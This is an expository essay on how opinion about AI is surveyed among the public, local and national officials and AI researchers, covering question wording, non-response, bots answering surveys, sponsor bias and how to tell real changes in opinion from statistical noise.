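Polls that leave out a "don't know" option can overstate how many people hold an opinion. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs over twenty years, 71% said fewer, 5% said more, 10% expected little difference and 14% chose "not sure". On another question in the same survey, Pew offered no such option and only 1% gave no answer. If Pew had left "not sure" out of the jobs question and the undecided had split like everyone else, 83% would have said fewer jobs. Eileen Yam of Pew told the careers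 organisation 80,000 Hours that the "not sure" share reaches the high teens or low twenties on some AI questions.

The way a question describes AI can also affect the answers. In January 2023 Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% expected more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities found 48% expecting more good and 31% more harm, its largest disagreement with any earlier poll. Monmouth's phrase may have made people imagine hostile machines. The answer options also differed. In Monmouth's poll 46% chose "equal", but Rethink Priorities offered finer gradations, so people who leaned slightly towards "good" may have said so instead.

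Reasons built into the answers can have a similar effect. In September 2026, Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do. Stopping development of powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated" was chosen by 30%, and slowing down by another 47%, for a total of 77%. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month found that just over half thought slowing AI development would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Quinnipiac's option to stop includes an argument in its favour, which may have attracted some people, though the polls differed in other ways too.

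Question order can distort polls of the public as well as ESPAI. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities randomised whether people saw the "agree" or the "support" question first, and whether the scale started with the positive or the negative end. Pew also switches the order of "more excited" and "more concerned". This stops order effects from pushing the total in one direction, though they can still affect each person's answer.

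All these effects are probably stronger when people have given a subject little thought. Yam says 95% of US adults have heard at least a little about AI, but people can hear of something without thinking much about it. Rethink Priorities worries about "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot because someone has asked. One way to detect them would be to ask the same people again a few weeks later. If many switched sides without any major news in between, the first answers were probably unreliable.

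A question with few options can hide mixed feelings. YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adults choose as many words as they liked to describe how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". These add up to 139%, so many people must have chosen at least two.

### Careless answers and machine-written answers

Members of opt-in panels often take surveys for money, and some click through without reading. If a share c of respondents is careless and a share g of those pick a certain answer, while a share t of the careful ones really hold the view, the poll will report

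(1 − c)t + cg.

Suppose 5% of respondents are careless and half of them tick "yes" to everything. A belief held by 59% of careful respondents will then come out at 58.6%, but one held by only 1% will come out at about 3.5%, more than three times the real share. Careless answers therefore have little effect on the result for the CAIS statement, but they could badly distort the size of a small, extreme group, such as people who think AI will probably cause extinction within ten years.

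In a 2022 Pew experiment with an opt-in sample, 12% of adults under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share is practically zero, so a poll with the same respondents might find that a tenth of young people held almost any strange belief.

Attention checks remove some people who are not reading the questions, but they probably miss someone who reads each question and gives a silly answer on purpose. Rethink Priorities dropped 79 of its 2,523 recruits in April 2023 and 96 of 2,503 in June, or 3 to 4%, for failing the checks, not consenting or not answering.

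Attention checks also fail to detect language models. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported in the journal *PNAS* that he had built a program that fills in surveys by itself, and that it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. People paid per survey have a reason to use such a program. Rethink Priorities ran its first two polls when chatbots were still new, so machine-written answers were probably rare, but pollsters using similar websites can no longer assume this.

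If enough respondents used chatbots to answer a poll question about extinction risk from AI, the public would seem to agree with the experts more than it does. The 241 language models that answered the ESPAI extinction question put the risk at about 10%, which was also the researchers' median in December 2024, up from 5% in 2023. The public's median was 15% in June 2023, on a somewhat different question.

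The most reliable defence is to choose the respondents instead of letting them volunteer. Gallup dials random telephone numbers and has interviewers talk to people, so nobody can sign up a thousand false respondents. Random selection doesn't stop a real panel member from pasting an online questionnaire into a chatbot, though the small payment for a single survey gives that person less reason to do it. Pollsters who must use volunteers can check identities, limit how many surveys an account may take, and add questions to which "yes" is almost certainly false, such as the one about submarines. These questions also let pollsters estimate how many careless answers remain.

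### Polls by interested sponsors

Organisations with a stake in the result run some of the polls about AI. The Seismic Foundation, for instance, where Trippenbach and Scala work, wants to mobilise the public against AI risks. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland.

Seismic found that people considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, which fits Gallup's results. It also found that 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. A year later, Pew found that 16% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on society, according to the news report *Only 16 percent of Americans think AI will have a positive impact* (2026). The countries and questions differ, but Seismic did not find a more frightened public than Pew did, even though a group like Seismic might be expected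 to exaggerate public alarm.

A sponsor can have more influence by choosing which questions to ask and how to use the results. Seismic tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about extinction performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. The test may be good evidence about which messages move people, but it doesn't show what people believe. Someone might find a message about extinction off-putting because it seems plausible.

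AI companies also run polls, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and opened its summary with their hopes (Anthropic, 2026). Curing diseases such as cancer was among the top three hopes of 48% of respondents. The simple margin of error for a sample this size is only 0.4 points, but people who hope for a cure may not expect one, and they may also want AI companies under much stricter control.

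Rethink Priorities isn't neutral either, since it hopes its findings will help people who work to reduce AI risk. Yet it found less support for a pause than YouGov did and much more optimism than Monmouth did. It also publishes its methods and draws attention to results that campaigners may not like, such as the low level of daily worry. A sponsor's interest is a good reason to read a poll's exact questions, but it isn't enough to judge the poll by.

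### Where the public stands in late 2026

The longest comparable series on Americans' general feelings about AI comes from Pew. In June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The concerned share was 37% in 2021, when Pew used slightly different wording, and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52% since. Among adults under 30, however, it still rose, from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

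Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said so, 8% said it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll ran from 24 to 28 September and used a probability panel. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast". Of all adults, 39% trust neither party to handle AI well.

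The parties differ more over how serious the dangers are. In a September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. In October, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. The figure for all adults was 33%, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

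That 33% may reflect much the same opinion as the 73% Quinnipiac found a few weeks earlier. Quinnipiac's figure combines 38% who were "very concerned" about a threat to human survival with 35% who were "somewhat concerned". The first group is close in size to the third of adults who see a high risk. Adding the second group in a headline makes the public seem more frightened.

People are more worried about dangers other than extinction, so a poll that asks only about extinction would miss most people's main fears. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers, and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own.

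Americans also tend to expect more harm to others than to themselves. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but only 49% said it was bad for them personally. In Pew's survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), a Gallup report, found that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, though that was up seven points from a year before. The questions aren't identical, since Pew asked about the next twenty years, and a worker close to retirement can expect there to be fewer jobs by then without fearing for her own.

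Polls of Americans are a poor guide to opinion about AI in the rest of the world. Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement in 24 other countries, and in many of them concern was lower than in the United States (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Most of the polls in this section, including all of Rethink Priorities', covered only Americans.

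## How are policymakers and AI governance specialists surveyed?

A pollster surveying the US Senate has only a hundred people to ask and cannot replace those who refuse, whereas one surveying the American public can call more people. Legislators are busy and often leave questionnaires to their staff, so the answers may show what an assistant thinks, or what the assistant believes the politician would want to say. Legislators also have reason to be guarded, since a frank answer could annoy their party or end up in an opponent's advertisement.

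Answers are also harder to keep secret in a small group. Suppose 40 of 51 respondents support a new rule, and a table shows that 40 of the 50 who work outside government support it. The one respondent in government must then be against it or undecided, and colleagues may well know who that is. Pollsters can merge or omit such small categories, but readers then lose some of the comparisons they would find most interesting.

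Local officials are more numerous but not much easier to reach. Part-time officials often have no public office or full-time staff, according to *From Data to Diversity*, from the Center for American Women and Politics at Rutgers University. Texting municipal officials who had not responded raised the response rate by 10 percent.

Krause, Fatemi and colleagues, in *What is the future of survey-based data collection for local government research?*, reviewed 176 surveys from 27 countries and found a clear decline in response rates among local officials, which was steeper for online surveys. In late 2021, they surveyed staff in 2,049 US city governments online. After an invitation and three reminders, slightly over 13% had completed the survey. They then tried paper questionnaires, postcards with a QR code and telephone calls on randomly chosen groups of the remaining cities. Paper questionnaires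 brought in the most responses, at a cost of a little over $25 per extra response. Some officials now complain of survey fatigue, so Krause and colleagues want researchers to share data instead of repeatedly questioning the same people.

### The finite-population correction

Small populations have one statistical advantage. The usual formula for the standard error assumes that the sample is a tiny part of the population. If a pollster draws n people at random from a population of N and n is a sizeable part of N, the error is smaller. One multiplies the standard error by the finite-population correction:

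√( (N − n) / (N − 1) ).

With 150 replies from 600 legislators, the ordinary margin of error for a share near 50% is 8.0 percentage points. The finite population correction multiplies this by the square root of 450/599, or about 0.87, which reduces the margin to 6.9 points. If all 600 replied, the correction would be zero, because the pollster would not have to infer anyone's opinion. For a sample of 5% of the population, the correction reduces the margin by only about a fortieth, so pollsters can ignore it in national surveys.

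But the correction assumes that the 150 are a random sample. In practice a pollster would probably invite all 600, and the 150 would be those who chose to reply. If half of them want stricter AI laws, the corrected range is 43 to 57%. But if only 30% of the 450 who did not reply agree, the true share is 35%. The correction makes the range look more precise but does not reduce the error caused by missing replies.

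### Local US officials before and after ChatGPT

GovAI surveyed local US officials in spring 2022 and again in spring 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They knew of only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials that focused on uses such as self-driving cars.

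CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys state and local officials, drew random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It obtained 524 complete responses in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Different people answered in each wave, making this a repeated cross-section. Hatz and colleagues give no response rate, so readers can't calculate the worst-case range.

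The main changes were large:

| Share of local officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Agreed, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| Agreed, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| Expected AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expected it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

The rise in support for regulation is too large to be explained by sampling error. Changes in the sample's party mix don't explain it either, since the 2023 sample had slightly more Republicans, who are less supportive of regulation. Support rose more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the difference was not statistically significant, and support among Democrats had less room to rise.

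The officials who answered came from somewhat larger, better educated and more Democratic places than local officials in general. The percentages in the table are unweighted, so they may overstate support for regulation, but probably only slightly. If five in every hundred respondents had been Republicans instead of Democrats, support in 2023 would have been less than one percentage point lower. A larger concern is that officials interested in AI may have been more willing to answer, and more officials may have been interested after ChatGPT appeared. Weighting by town characteristics can't correct for this.

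Officials had become much gloomier about AI's overall effect, but Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in what officials expected for jobs, democracy or any other specific subject. This result depends on how the analysis treats "don't know" answers, which about a fifth of respondents gave on some questions. The main analysis counts them as neutral, which can understate a change in opinion. Suppose 40 of 100 officials answer "don't know" in both years, while the average answer of the other 60 falls from −0.5 to −1 on a scale from −2 to 2. If the 40 count as zero, the overall average falls from −0.3 to −0.6, a drop of 0.3 instead of the 0.5 among officials with an opinion.

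A second analysis used a statistical model to fill in missing opinions from each official's other answers. In this analysis, expectations about jobs, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation all worsened significantly between the two waves. Neither method is obviously right. The first treats officials who don't know as if they expected no effect, while the model may assign opinions to people who have none. The survey is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT left officials' specific expectations unchanged.

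The survey also tested whether thinking about the distant future affected the answers. Before the question about 2100, randomly chosen officials read that some children born in their community today might still be alive then. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other officials.

Across both waves, 80% of officials favoured stricter data privacy rules and 72% favoured rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, while 58% opposed a universal basic income. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, so each figure comes from roughly 340 people, with a margin of error of about five points. More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Many were therefore judging policies they didn't expect to deal with, and their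 support might weaken once they had to consider costs.

These answers are now more than three years old and don't cover state or federal politicians. Repeating the survey looks feasible, since CivicPulse still surveys local officials. Its *Polarization in America* (2026), the third in a series on political division, reports a survey from December 2025.

### Officials in Washington

Some recent surveys reach national officials but ask about narrower subjects. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports on a Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, in which 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. This measures their use of AI, not their fears about it. That use could also complicate future surveys, because an aide who consults a chatbot about AI policy may give the chatbot's answer as the office's opinion.

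In another survey, 57% of congressional aides preferred a "reasonable combination" of federal and state AI rules to a single federal mandate, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). Few people would object to an option described as reasonable, so a neutral wording might have produced a smaller majority. The roughly 12,000 aides in Congress are 27 years old on average, and they may not share the views of the members they work for.

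A survey of national security practitioners dealt more directly with catastrophic risk. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) examined how policymakers, military planners and technical experts weigh the danger of losing control of advanced AI against its benefits. The survey had 111 respondents, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran it with support from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

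The survey compares each respondent's estimate of the risk of catastrophe with the level of risk that respondent would accept. A majority gave an estimate at or above their acceptable level. The idea for the comparison came from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to decide whether to go ahead with the first atomic bomb, given the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere.

This comparison is more informative than an estimate alone. An official who puts the risk at 2% and would accept no more than 1% has more reason to object to current policy than one who puts it at 10% and would accept 20%. But "at or above" includes ties, and people often give round numbers. Anyone who answered 5% to both questions is counted in the majority, along with people who think the risk is many times higher than they would accept.

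In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the think tank, say the sample size was meant to prevent a bias in either direction. But a larger sample reduces only random error, which is about nine points for 111 people. It does not reduce bias. Respondents also disagreed about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered, and an average risk estimate would hide that disagreement.

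Researchers can also study politicians' views without surveying them. For *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, a reporter at the Washington news outlet NOTUS collected public statements and proposed bills from as many members as possible. Views largely followed party lines, with Democrats wanting more safeguards and most Republicans preferring a hands-off approach. By contrast, 68% of Republicans among local officials surveyed in 2023 supported regulation. The two groups held different offices and were studied at different times, but the method may also explain part of the contrast, since politicians have to consider their party's position more when speaking in public than when answering a confidential questionnaire.

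Researchers who rely on public statements can also easily mistake silence for an opinion. *What Washington Says About AGI* scores members of Congress on what they say about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, and concludes that about 20 of them take the prospect seriously. One of its scales measures how far concern about China drives a member's views on AI. Members score zero if they consider US-China relations irrelevant or if they never mention China. Those who never mention China may still care a great deal about it, so the average score could understate the concern in Congress.

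### What specialists think AI companies should do

In April and May 2023, GovAI asked specialists which safety practices companies trying to build AGI should adopt. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 people and received 51 responses (55.4%). They chose relevant sectors, then organisations within those sectors, then individuals, and added some experts from elsewhere. This is a purposive sample, meaning that researchers select people for their knowledge rather than at random.

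Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2% agreed with a statement. For each of seven practices, including assessing risks before releasing a model and having outsiders audit it, 98% agreed. Even the least popular practice, notifying other companies before releasing a powerful model, had an average rating of 0.4.

Non-response can't reverse the majority in the strongest of these results. If 50 of the 51 respondents favoured audits and all 41 people who did not reply opposed them, 54% of the 92 would still be in favour. The main weakness is the list of people invited. Schuett and colleagues admit that it probably favoured experts they knew and may have left out important ones. At least one respondent worked at GovAI. A list with more engineers from aviation or nuclear power, or more critics of the idea of AGI, might have produced less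 agreement.

The statements were also easy to agree with, because most recommended a sensible practice for companies without specifying when, how thoroughly or at what cost to adopt it. An expert could support outside audits but oppose a particular law requiring them. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, but they consider such wording useful for finding principles that others can later make specific. About a quarter answered "don't know" on enterprise risk management, a general framework for handling an organisation's risks, so respondents were not simply ticking "agree" throughout.

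People from AI companies agreed more strongly (1.54 on average) than those from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). These differences look very certain in the published test, but it counts every rating as independent evidence, so one enthusiastic person can contribute up to 50 high ratings. There were only 25 people from companies and 13 from each of the other groups. The sectors did not differ significantly on any individual practice.

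To protect respondents, GovAI collected names and opinions in separate questionnaires, withheld the demographic data and paraphrased their suggestions. Publishing a detailed table of the answers would still be risky because 33 respondents agreed to be named on a public list.

GovAI also held an online workshop about these practices on 5 May, three days before the survey closed. Twenty-one of the people it had invited to the survey attended and received a reminder to take part. This probably helped the response rate, but attendees who answered afterwards had just heard colleagues discuss the subject, so the answers may not all be independent.

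### Which disasters specialists expect, and what went wrong in asking

In another survey, three researchers asked prominent AI safety and governance specialists which existential-risk scenarios they found most likely. The survey described five ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Respondents gave a probability for each and rated their certainty from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

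Several respondents pointed out that the scenarios overlapped. Adding up the answers would therefore exaggerate the danger. For example, if two scenarios each have a 40% chance and there is a 30% chance that both describe what happens, the chance of at least one is 50%, not 80%. Ranking the scenarios would also be misleading, because it would suggest they were alternatives when they could occur together.

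The team had tested the draft in about ten walkthroughs on calls, much like the tests AI Impacts runs before each round of ESPAI. Testers were good at noticing problems but not at fixing them. After one tester persuaded the team to change whether the scenarios were mutually exclusive, the next wanted the old version back. The team could run only a limited number of tests because the most useful testers came from the small group it wanted to survey.

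Testing could not make up for concepts that the field had not settled. The survey team also tried to find out whether "general" or "specific" arguments had led people to work on AI risk, but some respondents rejected or misunderstood the distinction, and the team could draw no clear conclusion. Those respondents made the problem visible, but when people interpret a term such as "existential catastrophe" differently without saying so, the organisers may average answers to different questions without noticing.

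The team later thought it should have asked more open questions or considered interviews, where the interviewer can check what a person means and fix a bad question after the first few conversations. The field is so small that interviewing a large share of its specialists might take less time than perfecting a questionnaire. A survey specialist who commented on these lessons warned that open questions tire respondents, who may then answer the remaining questions less carefully or give up. The commenter suggested running the interviews as a separate study, before or after the survey.

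The organisers had not decided in advance how they would analyse the answers, and had hoped that patterns would emerge. Reviewers found the first set of conclusions flawed, so the team had to redo the analysis. It now recommends publishing the hypotheses and methods before collecting data, and practising the analysis on about ten responses, which the organisers could make up.

The three had also promised that nobody else would see the raw answers, so they could not bring in more people when they needed help with the analysis. None of them had survey experience, and their broadest advice is to include at least one person who has it.

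## When the numbers move, has opinion changed?

Between 2022 and 2023, support for regulating AI rose by 18 points among local US officials, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. Few other surveys show a change so large or with so obvious a cause. A figure can move from one wave to the next for at least six reasons, and only one of them is that people have changed their minds:

| Why the figure moves | Example |
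|---|---|
| People change their minds | A researcher who answered 1% last year now believes 10% |
| Different people answer | More sceptics than last year ignore the invitation |
| The pollster changes the wording or order | The extinction question now follows one about deepfakes |
| The same words come to mean something else | "AI" now makes people think of chatbots instead of film robots |
| The pollster changes the method | An online form replaces telephone interviews |
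| Chance | The random draw happens to include more worried people |

Several of these can happen at once and move a figure in opposite directions, so opinion may have changed even when the figure stays the same.

### How much could be chance?

Two polls each have a sampling error, so the difference between them has a larger error than either poll alone. For shares p₁ and p₂ in random samples of n₁ and n₂ different people, the standard error of the difference is

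√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

If two polls each survey 1,000 people and find shares near 50%, the standard error of the change between them is 2.2 points. The margin of error for the change is then 4.4 points, compared with 3.1 for each poll. A rise of four points may therefore be due to chance, even though it exceeds the margin reported for each poll.

In Pulse, the tracking survey by Rethink Priorities, the share of US adults who worried about AI "only a little bit" fell from 41% in mid-2024 to 37% in early 2025. The second wave had about 5,600 respondents. If the first was the same size, the standard error of the difference is

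√( 0.41 × 0.59/5,600 + 0.37 × 0.63/5,600 ) = 0.0092,

or 0.9 points, which gives a margin of 1.8 points. The fall of four points is therefore probably not chance, even if weighting adds some error. The share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 27% to 29%, and here the margin is 1.7 points. Both shares are rounded, so the rise could be anything from one to three points and may well be chance.

A change can be statistically clear but small. The probability of superiority between these two waves was only 51%, where 50% would mean no difference.

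### A median that doubled

The median answer to ESPAI's general extinction question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but answers bunch at round numbers. If nobody answers between 5% and 10%, the median jumps from 5% or below to 10% once more than half of respondents say 10% or more. In 2023, 47% already said at least 10%, so a small shift in answers could have doubled the median.

The best comparison would use the same question in both years, but Portfolio gives the 2024 share, 51%, only for the three versions of the question combined. For 2023, Grace and colleagues report 47% for the general version, 51% for the one about losing control of AI, and 41% for the one limited to a hundred years. Weighted by the number of people who answered each version, these average 46.5%. If AI Impacts used the three versions in the same proportions in 2024, the share rose by 4.5 points, with a margin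 of error of 3.2 points. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the rise, but the true change could be little more than one point. Comparing the combined 51% with a single 2023 version could show anything from no change to a rise of ten points.

Grace and colleagues describe the 2023 shares as people who answered "at least" 10% in one place and "greater than" 10% in another. The difference matters because many people answer exactly 10%. "At least" must be right, because the median for the version about losing control was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% had answered above 10%.

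The mean answer to the general question rose 2.1 points, from 16.2% to 18.3%. The margin of error for that change depends on the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers are spread. If the standard deviation was about 23 points in both years and half of the 2024 respondents saw this version of the question, the margin is also about 2.1 points.

A median can also stay the same while the answers change a lot. On ESPAI's older question, about how likely HLMI is to have "extremely bad" long-run effects, the median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. But the share who said at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The fall in the share was well beyond its margin of 4.5 points and more than twice the later rise that doubled the other median.

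To avoid both mistakes, AI Impacts could publish the share of respondents whose answers were at or above several levels, such as 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50%, for each version of the question in each year. Grace and colleagues have made the anonymised 2023 answers public, so anyone can calculate these shares for that year.

### Different people, or different questions?

The share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, but this does not prove that researchers became less worried. Only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey, compared with 95% in 2023. Of the 738 respondents in 2022, 559 answered this question. If none of the other 179 would have said 10% or more, the 2022 share would have been 36%, and there would have been no fall. That is a worst case, but it shows that people dropping out could have produced much of the change.

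Question order is another possible cause. In 2023, Grace and colleagues added questions about specific dangers, and about half the respondents saw these before any mention of extinction. AI Impacts chose this half at random, so comparing the two halves' answers would show how much the order mattered.

The list of people invited also changed between 2022 and 2023, from authors at two conferences to authors at six venues. Such a change can create a trend by itself. Suppose 40% of authors at the two old conferences are worried, and 60% of authors at the new venues. A survey of only the first group finds 40%. If the next survey draws 58% of its respondents from the old conferences and 42% from the new venues, it finds

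0.58 × 40% + 0.42 × 60% = 48.4%,

although nobody has changed their mind.

Grace and colleagues could check for this because 58% of the people who opened the 2023 survey had published at one of the two original conferences. This group's HLMI date differed from the others' by only about three months, so the four added venues can't explain why the date moved 13 years earlier. For full automation of labour (FAOL), the difference was about six years, which is still small compared with the 48-year shift in the FAOL date. For most other milestones, the two groups' dates differed by less than a year.

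The check doesn't account for changes in who publishes at the original conferences. As companies publish less there, their researchers disappear from the list. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics, the average forecast will move later even if every individual's forecast stays the same. AI Impacts could partly correct for this by reporting results for academics and company researchers separately in each wave.

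Small early samples make some comparisons unreliable. The forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. However, Grace and colleagues report only 97 responses for 2016, before removing invalid ones, and 202 for 2022. The general extinction question had only 149 answers in 2022, so a change of up to about eight points between 2022 and 2023 in the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more could be due to chance.

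### The same words, ten years later

AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from wave to wave so that it can report changes over time. It asks some respondents for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, although the last period for most other milestones is 50 years. The 40 got into an early survey by accident, and AI Impacts has kept it for consistency. This is sensible, because even a small correction could look like a change of opinion. In 2023, the HLMI date differed by 17 years depending on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities.

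The meaning of a question can change while its words stay the same. In 2016, many members of the public probably thought of robots or films when they heard "AI", whereas now they may think of a chatbot they use at work. Researchers' vocabulary has changed too. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 22.3% of the 103 researchers said artificial general intelligence already exists, according to Playtech. Cybernews defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. A question about when it "will" arrive would no longer make sense to those respondents.

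Words such as "current" are especially likely to change meaning between surveys. ESPAI asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". The share who wanted more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. If society gave this research higher priority over this period, "more" meant a higher level in 2024 than in 2016, and the nearly flat share since 2022 may hide a growing wish for safety research. Similarly, someone who preferred the "current speed" of AI progress in both 2023 and 2024 may have accepted a faster pace the second time.

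ESPAI also still includes every task from the 2016 survey, whether or not machines can now do it. The tasks include writing a good school history essay and simple Python code. Respondents who think a machine can already do a task have to say so by answering a question about how many years it will take.

Keeping tasks that machines have already achieved in a survey can make researchers look more pessimistic about the pace of progress. Suppose the 2016 forecast for a task was 2021, and machines achieved it that year. A forecast made in 2023 can't be earlier than 2023, so the task's date moves at least two years later even though the first forecast was right. Grace and colleagues found that 15 of 18 tasks had later dates than in 2016. Some of these forecasts probably moved because progress was slower than expected, but the achieved tasks should be counted separately.

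The forecast date for HLMI went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether researchers had learned from progress or were following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. That habit alone can't explain the whole series, because the distance shrank from 45 years to 24, and then to 18 in 2024. But the last two figures fall within the habitual range, and if the date is still about 18 years away in several future surveys, habit will look like a better explanation.

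### Changing a question without losing the trend

To replace an outdated question, pollsters can give a random half of the sample the old wording and the other half the new wording in the same wave. Answers to the old wording can then be compared with those from earlier waves.

In a later wave of Pulse, Rethink Priorities used both an old and a new wording of its statement about AI ethics. The old wording, which compared ethical problems with more speculative harms, averaged about the same as in the first wave, while the new one averaged 0.4 points higher. If Rethink Priorities had used only the new wording, it might have reported the effect of that change as growing concern about AI ethics.

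Sometimes the wording does not matter. In 2023 AI Impacts gave half its respondents an extra example of AI safety research, about bias in AI systems. Their answers did not differ from the others', so AI Impacts combined the two groups.

A small poll that splits its sample to compare two wordings can detect only large wording effects. With 1,000 people in two halves of 500, the margin of error for the difference between the halves is 6.2 points, twice the margin for the whole sample.

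A pollster can also keep a fixed core of questions and add new ones. In 2023, ESPAI asked about 39 tasks, of which 32 were repeated from 2022 and the rest, including fine-tuning a language model, were new. The expected date for the 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier on average. Comparing the 2022 average with the average for all 39 tasks in 2023 would have mixed changes in opinion with changes in the list. Changing who is surveyed creates the same problem, so a survey with a new sampling frame should also report results for people who would have been eligible under the old one.

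### Asking the same people twice

A panel removes one reason for a change, since the same people answer each time. It also reduces chance. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two waves and r is the correlation between people's first and second answers, the standard error of the change is

√( s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂ ).

A panel, which surveys the same people each time, can detect smaller changes in opinion than separate samples of the same size. Suppose 1,000 people answer both times, about half hold some view, and the correlation between their first and second answers is 0.7, because most people keep their opinions. The margin of error for the change is then 2.4 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for two separate samples of 1,000.

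Taking part in a panel survey can change how people answer later waves. Someone who struggled with a question about extinction may read about the subject afterwards, or repeat the same answer next time to appear consistent. After several waves, the panel may be better informed about AI than the population it represents. To measure this effect, pollsters can ask a fresh sample the same questions in each wave and compare its answers with the panel's.

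ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, but it may have a similar problem, because many researchers have taken it before and others have read its results in the news. Someone who remembers the median was 5% might answer 5%. The expansion to six venues in 2023 reduced the proportion of people who could have taken it before, and the answers about existential risk stayed similar. This suggests that earlier participation has little effect, but directly comparing new and returning respondents would provide better evidence. That comparison still wouldn't measure the effect of news reports, which may have reached both groups.

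### An evening at Harvard

At the Harvard event of 11 March 2026, a small study surveyed the same people before and after they heard arguments that might change their minds. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, talked for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped to assess the effect of his own talk.

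About 180 people attended, and the organisers could match the answers of 89 who completed both surveys. The mean estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose much more, from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but respondents chose from only seven ranges, so this median could jump as easily as ESPAI's. More than half of the 89 chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher range in the second survey and 6 chose a lower one.

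People who knew little about the subject changed most. Of the 15 who had heard or read only "a little" about it, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two moved down and none moved up. These numbers are too small to show anything about experts in general.

The 29 to 6 split would be very unlikely if people had changed their answers at random, so it is good evidence that these people's answers rose during the evening. It is weaker evidence that their beliefs changed, because after an hour of arguments that AI is dangerous, some may have felt that a higher answer was expected, even in an anonymous poll. There was no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk. Nobody was surveyed again later, so the effect may have faded within a week.

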